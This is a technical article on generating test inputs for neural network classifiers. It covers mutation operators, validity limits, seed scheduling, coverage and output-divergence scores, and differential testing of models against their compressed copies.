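# Generating test inputs for neural networks with coverage scores and output disagreement

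## What it means to test a neural network with generated inputs

Testing a neural network with generated inputs means altering existing examples, running the network on them, and looking for wrong outputs. Software engineers were testing ordinary programs with generated inputs well before anyone tried it on networks. The work on networks began in 2017 with *DeepXplore*, a tool that Pei and colleagues built to find errors in image classifiers, malware detectors and driving software. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers from the years since.

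Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier f takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a probability vector f(x) = [p₁, p₂, …, pₙ], with one probability for each of n possible labels. The label with the highest probability is the top-1 label, usually called the network's prediction. A network that reads handwritten digits has ten labels, and for some image it might return 0.90 for "4", 0.07 for "9" and tiny values for the rest. The top-1 label is "4", and it would still be "4" if the 0.90 fell to 0.55. The vector can therefore change a lot without changing the prediction, which several of the methods depend on.

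### What a fixed test set leaves out

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy. They hold back part of their labelled data during training, run the trained network on it, and count how often the network's highest-scoring label matches the label a person assigned. The held-back examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so accuracy measures how often the network is right on the kinds of input that someone thought to collect.

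Unusual combinations tend to be missing from such a collection. *DeepXplore* illustrates this with a toy network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Suppose the network fails only when the neurons that respond to noses and the neurons that respond to red are both strongly active. Ordinary test images will not reveal the error, because hardly any picture shows a red nose, as a picture of a clown might. The paper's tool found a real error in Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving platform, where the network correctly steered left for one road image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same image.

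Accuracy can also hide differences between two models. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared LeNet-1, a small digit-reading network, with a copy that stores its weights at lower precision. Both were 97.88% accurate, and they gave different top-1 labels on only 9 of the 10,000 test images. Tian and colleagues then altered the test images on which the models agreed, using noise, blur and random pixel changes. Every one of these images led to a triggering input, meaning an input on which the two models give different top-1 labels.

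That result shows that the 9 disagreements in the test set were a very poor guide to how many exist among similar inputs. It doesn't estimate how often the two networks would disagree in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find disagreements and some of the altered digits may not look like anything a person would write.

### The oracle problem

The obvious remedy would be more test data. Generating images costs almost nothing, but determining the right answer for each one is expensive. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. For an image from the test set, the human label serves as the oracle. A generated image has no label, and paying people to label each one would cancel the saving. In some fields, even experts struggle to label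 inputs. *DeepXplore* notes that a security professional will have trouble telling whether an executable file is malicious without running it.

A few failures can be recognized without knowing the correct label. McKeeman (1998) wrote in *Differential Testing for Software* that "a crash is never the right answer," and neural networks have a rough equivalent in numerical errors, where a calculation produces a value that is not a number. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, trained a digit classifier with a deliberately badly written loss function, checked that no image in the dataset caused such an error, and then quickly found mutated images that did. Wrong labels are harder to detect because they look just like right ones, and testers commonly use three substitutes for a human judge to find them.

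The simplest way to decide the correct answer for a generated input is to reuse the label of its seed, the existing example that was mutated. If the seed shows a "4" and the change is small enough, the altered image still shows a "4", and any other answer is an error. Odena and Goodfellow offer an option that limits the L∞ distance from the seed, which is the largest change to any single pixel, so that the image plausibly stays in its original class. A loose limit risks marking a correct answer as wrong because the image really has changed into something else, while a tight one confines the test to images very close to the seeds. *DeepXplore* objects that methods relying on invisible perturbations are confined in the same way, since a person would have to look at the image again after a larger change.

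Differential testing works without the label. The tester runs two or more comparable systems on the same input and treats a difference between their outputs as a sign of error. McKeeman tested C compilers this way, running automatically generated programs through several compilers and investigating the cases where the results differed. He described this as trading computer time for human effort, because a machine can run millions of dull tests to find a few interesting ones. *DeepXplore* applies the idea to networks that different teams trained for the same task. If one driving network turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably mistaken.

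Differential testing misses any error that all the systems share. It also raises false alarms. McKeeman's came from places where the C standard leaves a choice to the compiler, so two compilers could differ and both be correct. In image classification, the same problem arises when a picture is so degraded that no single label is right, and a disagreement between two classifiers is then very little evidence of an error. The method also needs a second system, a limit that *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) singles out.

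A tester with only one model can instead use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the model's outputs on different inputs satisfy a required relation. *DeepEvolution* (2019) gives the example of a routine that computes sines. Because sin(x) must equal sin(π − x), a tester can catch a fault without knowing either value. A relation can also specify how the output should change, as in the rule f(x) = −f(−x), which is the example used in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (Mu et al., 2025). For image classifiers, the usual relation is that blur, a small rotation or a change of brightness should not change the top-1 label.

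In practice this often amounts to the same check as reusing the seed's label, but a relation compares two outputs of the model, so it also works on unlabelled seeds. However, a classifier that gives the seed and the mutated image the same wrong label still passes. Somebody also has to think of the relation, and Barr and colleagues call automating that discovery the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

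### Comparing a model with its compressed copy

This literature repeatedly uses differential testing to compare a network with a compressed model, a smaller version that should behave like the original. Developers compress large networks because they are too slow or too big for phones and other small devices. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32. Distillation trains a small "student" network to mimic the outputs of the large "teacher".

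Differential testing suits compressed models especially well because the original model already serves as the second system, and the developer wants the two to agree. McKeeman identified software that must duplicate an existing application's behaviour as a good candidate for the method. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe a similar practice for ordinary code, in which engineers run two versions of one system on the same input. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Sometimes the compressed model will give the right label and the original the wrong one, and whether that counts as a fault depends on whether the developer wanted a faithful copy or a correct one.

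Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters imperceptibly so that a single model misclassifies them. Few of them are also triggering inputs, which make a model and its compressed version disagree. Tian and colleagues made adversarial examples from the digit dataset with two standard attacks and tried them on three compressed models. On average, only 18.6 out of 10,000 caused a disagreement between the original and compressed models. A search for disagreements therefore has to use the outputs of both models.

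### Coverage-guided fuzzing of ordinary programs

The search procedure comes from software testing. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether it crashes or hangs. Coverage-guided fuzzing also records what the program does on each input and uses that record to choose which inputs to alter next. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes how one widely used fuzzer does this. The tool loads some initial files into a queue, takes the next one, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged, and mutates it repeatedly. While the program runs, the fuzzer records the transitions between parts of the code. Most mutated files produce only transitions it has already recorded, and it discards them. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a file that produces a new transition joins the queue as a starting point for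 later rounds, without automatically replacing earlier files. A mutation that causes no failure can therefore still be useful, because mutating it further may cause one.

Ordinary code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A network is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element of the result. Odena and Goodfellow explain that many of the branches in the underlying code depend on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes, so pictures of a cat and a truck will often run the same lines and take the same branches. For most of the networks tested with *DeepXplore*, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

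Only the numbers flowing through the code differ from input to input, so a coverage criterion for networks measures how much of that numerical behaviour a set of inputs has exercised. The earliest criterion was neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one input activates. All such criteria assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that exercising more of the model's internals makes errors more likely to surface. The reasoning is easy to follow for ordinary code, where a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. A network has no faulty line for a test to reach, so the assumption needs separate evidence for networks.

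### The generation loop

Tools in this field differ in many details, but most of them run some version of the following loop.

1. Choose a seed input, usually at random from a test set. When the oracle compares two models, the seed should be one on which they agree.
2. Apply a mutation operator, a rule that changes the input slightly, such as adding noise or blurring. Clip the result so that every pixel stays within the legal range.
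3. Run the model, or both models, on the mutated input and record the outputs. Some tools also record the activations of internal neurons.
4. Check the oracle. If it reports an error, save the input as a finding.
5. Otherwise compute the fitness score, the number that decides whether this input deserves further mutation.
6. Keep the input or discard it.
7. Repeat until the time or the number of runs is used up.

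The oracle checks whether an input triggers an error, and the score guides the search for such inputs. For most of the search the oracle returns "no error", which doesn't show which input to mutate next. Suppose the original model and its compressed copy both label a seed "4", with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88. One mutation changes these to 0.90 and 0.87, and another to 0.85 and 0.70. Neither produces a triggering input, but a score that measures the gap between the models would be higher for the second. The search would continue from there because further changes in that direction may eventually make the labels differ. A high score is only a reason to continue from an input, and every model may still classify that input correctly.

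DFLARE and TensorFuzz also differ in which inputs they keep. DFLARE, built by Tian and colleagues, keeps one image per seed and replaces it whenever a mutation scores at least as high. Changes therefore accumulate on one image, and the search resembles hill climbing from a single starting point. It stops at the first triggering input or when time runs out. TensorFuzz, like AFL++, adds each input with new coverage to a collection and can return to older members, so it searches in many directions. It continues collecting errors until someone stops it. Both DFLARE and TensorFuzz clip pixel values, but this ensures only that the result is a legal image file. A valid input in the stricter sense must still belong to the task and have a known correct label, which requires a further constraint, such as the distance limit from the seed.

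### Where each kind of score enters the loop

A score based on output divergence, a numerical measure of how far two outputs differ, requires a second model at step 3 and a comparison of the two probability vectors at step 5. It needs no record of earlier inputs, so the same image always gets the same score. For a coverage score, the tool reads neuron activations at step 3 and checks them at step 5 against everything earlier inputs have exercised, so an image that counts as new in the first minute may score zero an hour later. Novelty scores also depend on earlier inputs, but they measure distance, rewarding an input whose activations or outputs lie far from all those recorded so far.

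Guidance can also be used at other steps. Guo and colleagues describe tools that use coverage at step 1, to decide which seeds to prioritize, and at step 2, to steer the mutation. *DeepXplore* goes furthest in using a score to steer mutation. It calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise an objective that combines disagreement between models with neuron coverage, then alters the image accordingly. Without a score, the loop becomes unguided mutation with the same operators and budget, which is the natural baseline for judging whether any of this guidance is worth using.

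The choice of score also depends on what the tester can observe. Coverage requires access to a network's internal values, and *DeepXplore*'s method requires gradients, which measure how the output changes as the input changes. Compressed models often provide neither. Tian and colleagues point out that the software for running them, such as TensorFlow Lite, typically returns only the final output, and that gradients are not defined for a model whose weights are integers. For a model already installed on a phone, the tester may have only the probability vector from which to compute a score.

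## How seeds are chosen and mutated

The seeds and mutations determine which images the search can reach and whether an answer counted as wrong on one of those images is really an error.

### Mutation operators

Most mutation operators are familiar from photo editing. The simplest ones alter each pixel independently of its neighbours. A random pixel change overwrites some pixels with arbitrary values. Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel, while multiplicative noise scales each pixel by a random factor and so affects bright areas more than dark ones. In MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the backgrounds are black (pixel value zero), so Gaussian noise speckles them but multiplicative noise doesn't change them.

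Blurring mixes each pixel with those around it. An average blur takes the mean of the neighbourhood, while a Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more weight. A median blur takes the middle value, which removes isolated specks and keeps edges fairly sharp.

Guo and colleagues describe several other widely used operators. Brightness and contrast changes apply the same linear formula to every pixel. Affine operators shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. Some tools also simulate weather. For example, DeepTest, which tests driving software, adds fog and rain to road scenes. A driving network outputs a steering angle, and a slightly different angle in fog isn't necessarily wrong. DeepTest therefore accepts an error on the altered scene of up to λ times the mean squared error on the original, and the tester chooses λ.

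A few tools calculate the mutation from gradients. DLFuzz adds faint noise chosen to make a wrong answer more likely and to activate more neurons. *DeepXplore* restricts the mutation to effects such as a change of lighting or a small patch that hides part of the scene.

### Limits on how far an image may change

Any operator will destroy the picture if a tool applies it strongly or often enough. Tools usually guard against this with a limit on the distance from the seed. The fuzzer DeepHunter limits both L∞, the largest single-pixel change, and L₀, the number of pixels that differ. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, write a rule of this kind for a seed s and a mutated image s′:

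- if L₀(s, s′) < α × size(s), then L∞(s, s′) ≤ 255;
- otherwise L∞(s, s′) < β × 255.

Here size(s) is the number of pixels, 255 is the highest value a pixel can have, and the tester sets α and β between 0 and 1. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, a mutation could change up to 15 pixels by any amount, or any number of pixels by at most 50 grey levels each. These limits are meant to keep the digit recognizable.

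The distance has to be measured from the original seed. The pixel-changing tools that Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* either set no limit or limited each step separately, so a series of small steps could still add up to a ruined image.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of the changes some operators make. A slight rotation can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white, which counts as the largest possible change even though the digit looks the same. Li and colleagues use no affine operators because these may make an image unrecognizable.

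### Which seed to mutate next

Some tools sample their first seeds evenly from every class or pick images that lie far apart, rather than drawing them at random. Once the search has added its own images to the collection, the tool needs a rule for choosing among them. Fuzzing researchers call this seed scheduling.

*DeepHunter* (2018) applied this idea from ordinary fuzzing to neural networks of practical size. It mutates images in batches and uses feedback from earlier rounds to choose the next batch. Its developers tested it with six coverage criteria on seven networks and reported that guidance raised coverage significantly. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepHunter prioritises seeds it has mutated less often but gives heavily used seeds a minimum chance of selection. TensorFuzz instead favours seeds that recently produced new coverage.

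Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019), in *CAGFuzz*, express a preference for recent seeds as a formula. If seed bᵢ joined the collection at time tᵢ, its probability of selection at time t is

h(bᵢ, t) = e^(tᵢ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t).

The current time t cancels out of this fraction, so a seed is always about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that joined one unit of time earlier. If one seed joined at every step, the newest would have a 63% chance of selection and the one before it 23%. A tool using this rule therefore mostly mutates its newest seeds and soon almost never chooses the original test images.

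Li and colleagues change the rule for choosing seeds during the run. Early on, the tool is less likely to choose a seed the more often it has already chosen it. Later, the probability depends mostly on how much coverage the last iteration added, and small gains count for more because they have become rare. They compared this schedule with random and clustered sampling on six networks and three coverage criteria, and it reached the highest coverage in 15 of the 18 comparisons. On VGG-16, a large photograph classifier, it reached 50.9% on one criterion, compared with 46.8% for random sampling and 50.5% for clustering, so clustering gave most of the same improvement over random sampling.

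### Searching for mutations

DeepHunter and TensorFuzz schedule their seeds but mutate them at random. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) also chooses the mutations, by treating mutation as a game. One move selects a region of the image from a 3 × 3 grid, and the next selects a change of contrast, a change of brightness or a blur for that region. The game ends when the image differs too much from its seed, and the reward is the coverage that the mutated image adds to the test set.

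The tool plays this game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from board-game programs. It walks down the tree of moves it has already tried, adds a new move, continues at random, and then credits the reward to every move on the path. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

v + e√(ln N / n),

where v is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent and e is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so an early success doesn't stop it from exploring others.

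Demir and colleagues set each tool a target of about 1,000 images that raised coverage. DeepSmartFuzzer's largest lead over DeepHunter was on the criterion designed for TensorFuzz, which counts activation patterns far from all earlier ones. On the digit classifier LeNet-1, DeepSmartFuzzer found about 205 new patterns and DeepHunter found 29. Other margins were much smaller. On k-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's usual range into bands and counts the bands reached, DeepSmartFuzzer gained 2.9 percentage points on LeNet-1 and DeepHunter gained 2.3. DeepHunter did better in one comparison on LeNet-4. No tool raised plain neuron coverage on LeNet-1, and without coverage gains as a reward, DeepSmartFuzzer's tree search behaves much like random search.

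It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the tree search, because DeepSmartFuzzer also mutates one region at a time, whereas the other two tools mutate the whole image. Demir and colleagues also had to write their own version of DeepHunter because the original wasn't public, and TensorFuzz often reached the time limit with far fewer images than the others.

Li and colleagues then replaced the single coverage score with three because the criteria conflict. An image that drives neurons to extreme values covers less of their ordinary range. Their many-objective search keeps a population of 40 candidates. Each candidate lists regions, an operator for each region and a strength. The search gives priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on all three criteria together, then recombines and mutates them. When a candidate breaks the pixel limit, the tool may switch to tree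 search and change one region at a time.

The reported coverage gains, measured from the start of the run, are about 40 percentage points on the LeNet networks and 12 on VGG-16. In the same experiments, the best version's coverage ranged from half a point below DeepSmartFuzzer's to about seven points above it. It also needed much more time than random mutation. One many-objective variant took nearly 800 minutes on VGG-19, another large photograph classifier, and the faster tools weren't run for that long.

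The difference in errors was even smaller. On VGG-19, 52.2% of the images from the many-objective search caused a misclassification, compared with 48.4% of those from TensorFuzz. On LeNet-1, DeepHunter found the most errors, up to 101, compared with 87 for the many-objective search. Li and colleagues attribute results like this to DeepHunter's shifts and rotations, which can break the limits meant to preserve an image's meaning. If they are right, some of the extra errors may not be real errors.

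### When a reported failure is not a failure

A mutated image can mislead the tester in two ways. It may no longer be a valid input for the task, like a digit brightened until the whole picture is white. Or it may still be valid but have a different correct label, like a "5" that has turned into a "1", in which case the tool counts the network's correct answer as an error.

A classifier gives no warning in either case. Riccio and Tonella point out that a square-root routine should reject a negative number, but an animal classifier shown a car will output an animal label. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task, and they check separately whether that label matches the seed's. A valid image can still look quite unrealistic.

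One study tested five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, a network trained to produce new images like those in a dataset. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves the control points. For each generator, the study collected 100 misclassified images from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, all starting from the digit 5. It also collected 20 pizza images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for each generator except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way of drawing them. Two of the study's 220 crowd workers judged whether each image was valid, and images on which they disagreed were dropped.

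| Generator | MNIST: recognizable / label kept | SVHN: recognizable / label kept | ImageNet: recognizable / label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not run |

The second figure in each cell is a share of the recognizable images only. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of what share of reported failures were real. This estimate is 99% for DLFuzz on MNIST and about 8% for Sinvad on SVHN, where the tool produced convincing house numbers but most were no longer fives.

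These estimates are uncertain. The study used one starting class per dataset and only 20 ImageNet images per tool, so each ImageNet image changes a tool's result by five percentage points. The two workers agreed about validity on only 68% to 76% of the SVHN images, which are small and often blurred, so people might have misread some of the unaltered seeds too. Even so, the losses are too large for a tester to assume that a mutated image keeps its seed's label.

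### Automatic validity checks

Riccio and Tonella tested whether software could replace the human judges by comparing the workers' judgments with those of two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on the classifier's training data, so it rebuilds images like those well and others badly, and a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is invalid. DAIV uses a second dataset of unrelated images to help set the cut-off for reconstruction error, while SelfOracle needs only the training data and a chosen rate of false alarms.

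The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched human judgments 78% of the time. They did worst on images that were unusual but easy to read. Of the 93 DeepXplore digits on which the workers agreed, DAIV rejected 65 that people had accepted and SelfOracle rejected 60, largely because the backgrounds were no longer pure black. On ImageNet the validators matched human judgments 87% of the time, but only because they accepted every image, including the Sinvad pictures that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts.

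An autoencoder of this sort measures how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether a person can read it. It also can't detect that a "5" has become a "1", because a clear "1" resembles the training data too.

### Generative mutators

*CAGFuzz* was an early attempt to replace hand-written operators with a generative model. Zhang and colleagues split a dataset into halves X and Y and train a CycleGAN, which learns a mapping P from X to Y and a mapping Q from Y back to X. The mutated image is x′ = Q(P(x)). P may change the image considerably, but training penalizes any difference between x and x′, so x′ should differ only slightly from x. A separate network, VGG-19, then extracts a feature vector from each image. Zhang and colleagues assume that the meaning is unchanged if the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds 0.9.

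Zhang and colleagues used CAGFuzz to make 2,000 mutated images for each of three datasets and counted 1,898 errors in total. Their implementation of DeepHunter's eight operators produced 1,319 errors, and *DeepXplore* produced 72. CAGFuzz also reached the highest neuron coverage on six of nine networks, although its lead on the three ImageNet networks was at most slightly over one percentage point.

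Zhang and colleagues count errors by assuming that every image that passes CAGFuzz's similarity filter keeps its original label, and they report no human check of the labels. Two images can have similar features and different correct labels, and generative tools failed this way in Riccio and Tonella's study. CAGFuzz makes smaller changes than Sinvad and may well preserve more labels, but its 1,898 errors are an upper limit on the number of real errors until someone checks the images.

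Later tools build the constraint into the generator. Guo and colleagues describe several:

- Dola and colleagues (2021), who also devised DAIV, extended *DeepXplore*'s objective to favour images that a generative model considers probable.
- FuzzGAN (2022) gives the generator the intended class label along with the neurons it should activate.
- GENFUZZER (2023) redraws part of a picture from a text description with a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise.
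- DeepWalk (2024) finds a generative model's internal code for the seed and moves only through codes belonging to the same class.

These methods make a mutation less likely to change the input's label, but each depends on a model having learned the boundaries between classes. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues call generative mutation promising and relatively underexplored.

### Small changes and realistic ones

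Small pixel changes are usually the safest way to mutate a seed without changing its correct label, as DLFuzz's results on MNIST suggest, but they test only a narrow range of inputs. Riccio and Tonella argue that such corruption rarely occurs outside a deliberate attack unless the camera is faulty, which makes it more relevant to security than to ordinary use. Faint noise also won't produce a style of handwriting that no seed contains.

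Fog, rotation and generative models can change a seed more than small pixel changes do and can produce inputs closer to those a system will receive in use, but the seed's label becomes less reliable. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining generative models with small pixel changes. A generative model would first produce new images, an automatic validator would screen them, and those that pass would become seeds for small pixel changes. A person would still have to label each new seed, since the validators don't check labels, but that label could be reused for many small mutations of the seed.

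## Scores that measure disagreement between outputs

Comparing top-1 labels shows whether two models disagree, but it doesn't rank the many mutated images on which they still agree. Tools can rank those images by the probabilities behind the labels, because the probabilities change with nearly every mutation. Some tools look for images on which the two models' probabilities differ, while others look for images on which a single model is close to changing its label.

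### DeepXplore's joint objective

*DeepXplore* starts from a seed that all the models under test assign to the same class c. It picks one model at random, Fⱼ, and alters the image so that this model loses confidence in c while the others keep theirs. The score for this part of the task is

obj₁(x) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c],

where Fᵢ(x)[c] is the probability that model i gives to class c, and λ₁ sets the weight on lowering the chosen model's confidence. Suppose three models give a photograph probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94 for "car", and the tool picks the last of them. With λ₁ = 1 the score is 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.94 = 0.94. If an altered photograph gets 0.94, 0.90 and 0.60, the score rises to 1.24, even though all three models still answer "car".

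The full objective adds a neuron term. The tool picks a neuron n that no earlier input has activated and rewards the image for raising that neuron's output fₙ(x):

obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x).

The reason for this addition is that a search for differences alone might keep finding the same underlying fault in slightly different images.

Both terms are differentiable, so the tool can calculate how the objective changes with each pixel. It then adjusts the whole image by a small step in the direction that increases the objective, x ← x + s · ∂obj/∂x, where s is the step size, and repeats this until the labels differ. A random mutator has to test each change to see whether it raises the score, whereas the gradient gives the direction in advance.

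Following the gradient without limits would produce unrealistic inputs, so the tool restricts the changes it makes. To simulate lighting, it averages the gradient over the image and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. For Android apps, it can add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, but it can't remove any. This leaves the app's code unchanged.

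Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. They also varied λ₂ and measured how long the tool took to find its first disagreement, averaged over ten runs.

| Task and dataset | Networks | Seconds with λ₂ = 0.5 | Seconds with λ₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1.55 | 1.85 |
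| Steering from road scenes (Udacity) | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Malicious PDF files (Contagio) | three detectors | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Malicious Android apps (Drebin) | three detectors | 6.14 | 6.83 |

The tool found thousands of disagreements. In one, an Android malware detector classified a malicious app as benign after the tool added manifest entries such as a Bluetooth feature. The generated inputs activated about 34% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs, and retraining on the generated inputs raised accuracy by up to 3%.

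Giving the neuron term more weight slowed the search for a first disagreement on every dataset. The search uses the same steps to increase both the neuron term and the disagreement term, so more weight on one slows progress on the other. The neuron term may still be useful, because it is meant to add variety and the table measures only speed.

### Comparing one model with itself

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second model. Their tool compares a model's label for the seed with the same model's label for the mutated image. Its objective is

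obj = (c₁ + … + cₖ) − c + λ · (n₁ + … + nₘ),

where c is the probability of the seed's original label, c₁ to cₖ are the probabilities of the k next most likely labels, and n₁ to nₘ are the outputs of m neurons that the tool wants to activate. By default k is 4 and m is 10. Climbing this objective lowers the original label's probability and raises those of its closest competitors until one of them overtakes it. The tool's developers call this differential testing, but in the terms used so far it is metamorphic testing, since both outputs come from one model.

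On the same digit and photograph networks, with 20 seed images for each, DLFuzz found between 135% and 585% more inputs that exposed an error than DeepXplore did, and its changes to the images were about 90% smaller on average. On one photograph classifier, DLFuzz found 89 such inputs and DeepXplore found 13. Some of this lead arises because DeepXplore moves to the next seed after one disagreement, while DLFuzz can save several images from the same seed. DLFuzz also took less time per image on five of the six networks. On the sixth, ResNet50, it was 59% slower because it had to choose among about 94,000 neurons.

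When a tool compares a model's outputs before and after a mutation, it reports a false error if the mutation has changed the correct label. Guo, Jiang and colleagues inspected all 366 images that DLFuzz had generated and found that none had changed identity. Riccio and Tonella's crowd workers largely agreed about DLFuzz's digits but not about its house numbers. A comparison between two models is less affected by a changed label. If a "5" has become a clear "6", both models should classify it as a "6", and a disagreement still means that one of them is wrong.

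### Searching where a label is about to change

It is much harder to find an input that makes a network and its compressed copy disagree than one that makes two networks with different designs disagree. In *DiffChaser*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) used decision boundaries to find such inputs. A model's decision boundary is the set of images at which its label switches from one class to another. Compression usually shifts this boundary only slightly, so the images on which the two models disagree lie in a thin strip between the old boundary and the new one. Any image in that strip is close to a boundary, so at least one of the models gives two labels nearly equal probabilities.

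Their score, called k-uncertainty, measures how close a model is to such a tie. It uses logits, the raw outputs l₁, …, lₙ that a final step called softmax turns into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(lⱼ).

The score is T(0) − T(k), where T(0) is the largest logit and T(k) is the logit k places below it. Lower scores are better. With k = 1, the score is the gap between the two largest logits. This gap equals ln(p₍₁₎/p₍₂₎), where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two highest probabilities, and is zero when they tie. With a larger k, low scores identify images for which several labels have nearly equal logits.

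DiffChaser needs no gradients. It makes 1,000 noisy versions of the seed, scores them, and uses a genetic algorithm to exchange pixels between good candidates and change some pixels at random. An L∞ limit keeps the images close to the seed. DiffChaser scores half the candidates on the original model and half on the copy on a phone. If the copy's logits aren't available, it can score all the candidates on the original model and use the copy only to check for a disagreement.

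With k = 1, the search generally found the first disagreement soonest. On the LeNet networks it also produced more than twice as many distinct disagreements as with other settings, but on ResNet-20, which classifies small colour photographs, k made little difference. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that k = 1 reduces variety, because the search concentrates on the border between only two classes.

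The DiffChaser paper also compares its tool with DeepXplore and TensorFuzz on LeNet-1, LeNet-5 and ResNet-20. Each network had three quantized copies, with 1%, 50% or all of the weights cut from 32 bits to 16. Each tool had 120 seconds for each of 100 seeds. DiffChaser found a disagreement for every seed on the two more heavily quantized copies, and for 82% to 95% of seeds when only 1% of the weights had changed. DeepXplore never found disagreements for more than 21% of seeds, and TensorFuzz never for more than 40%.

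DeepXplore's formula suggests why it did so badly here. If two models are almost identical, F₁(x)[c] and F₂(x)[c] are nearly equal, and obj₁ reduces to about (1 − λ₁) · F₁(x)[c]. With λ₁ = 1, this is close to zero, and the search has almost nothing to increase. With any other value, the search mostly raises or lowers both models' confidence together. *DeepXplore* warns that it will take longer to find inputs that separate networks differing by only a neuron or two. The comparison is therefore good evidence about compressed models but little evidence about DeepXplore's value for networks that different teams have trained.

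Tian and colleagues object that k-uncertainty does not compare the two models. An image on which both models are equally uncertain gets an excellent score even if their decision boundaries coincide there, and searching near it may find no inputs on which the models disagree.

Some independent evidence suggests that disagreements tend to occur near a tie, but not always. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) compared ordinary inputs with inputs on which original and quantized models disagreed, and found the latter clearly more uncertain on several measures. It also found a few "extreme disagreements", on which the original model was highly confident. All came from 8-bit models made with TensorFlow Lite, which suggests, according to the paper, that this form of quantization moves the decision boundary a long way in some areas. A search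 for only uncertain images could easily miss these disagreements.

### Measuring the distance between two outputs

The alternative is to score the difference between the models directly. The simplest measure is the gap between their top-1 probabilities, |p_f − p_g|, which DFLARE uses as one part of its score. This gap ignores every other label. For example, it is zero for the vectors [0.50, 0.45, 0.05] and [0.50, 0.05, 0.45], although the second label has a probability of 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other.

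Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole vectors. For probability vectors Q and R, it is

D(Q‖R) = Σᵢ Q(i) ln(Q(i)/R(i)).

Its value depends on which vector comes first, and it has no upper limit. Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022), in *DiverGet*, therefore chose Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each vector with their average M = (Q + R)/2:

J(Q, R) = ½ D(Q‖M) + ½ D(R‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever vector comes first. It is zero for identical vectors and, with natural logarithms, at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For the two vectors above, it is 0.18.

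DiverGet also offers a score based on activations. It records which of the bands used in k-multisection neuron coverage an image reaches in the original network and which it reaches in the quantized one. It gives higher scores to images when the two sets of bands overlap less. Its developers call this a coverage-based score, but unlike the coverage scores described earlier, it does not require a record of previous images.

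They tested both scores on networks that classify land cover from hyperspectral images, which record a scene in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands. The mutations imitate problems such as dead sensor lines, lost bands and noise, and experts in hyperspectral imaging helped design them. The tool searches for the settings of these mutations instead of individual pixel values. It discards any image with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a standard measure of how much a distortion has degraded an image) below 20 decibels.

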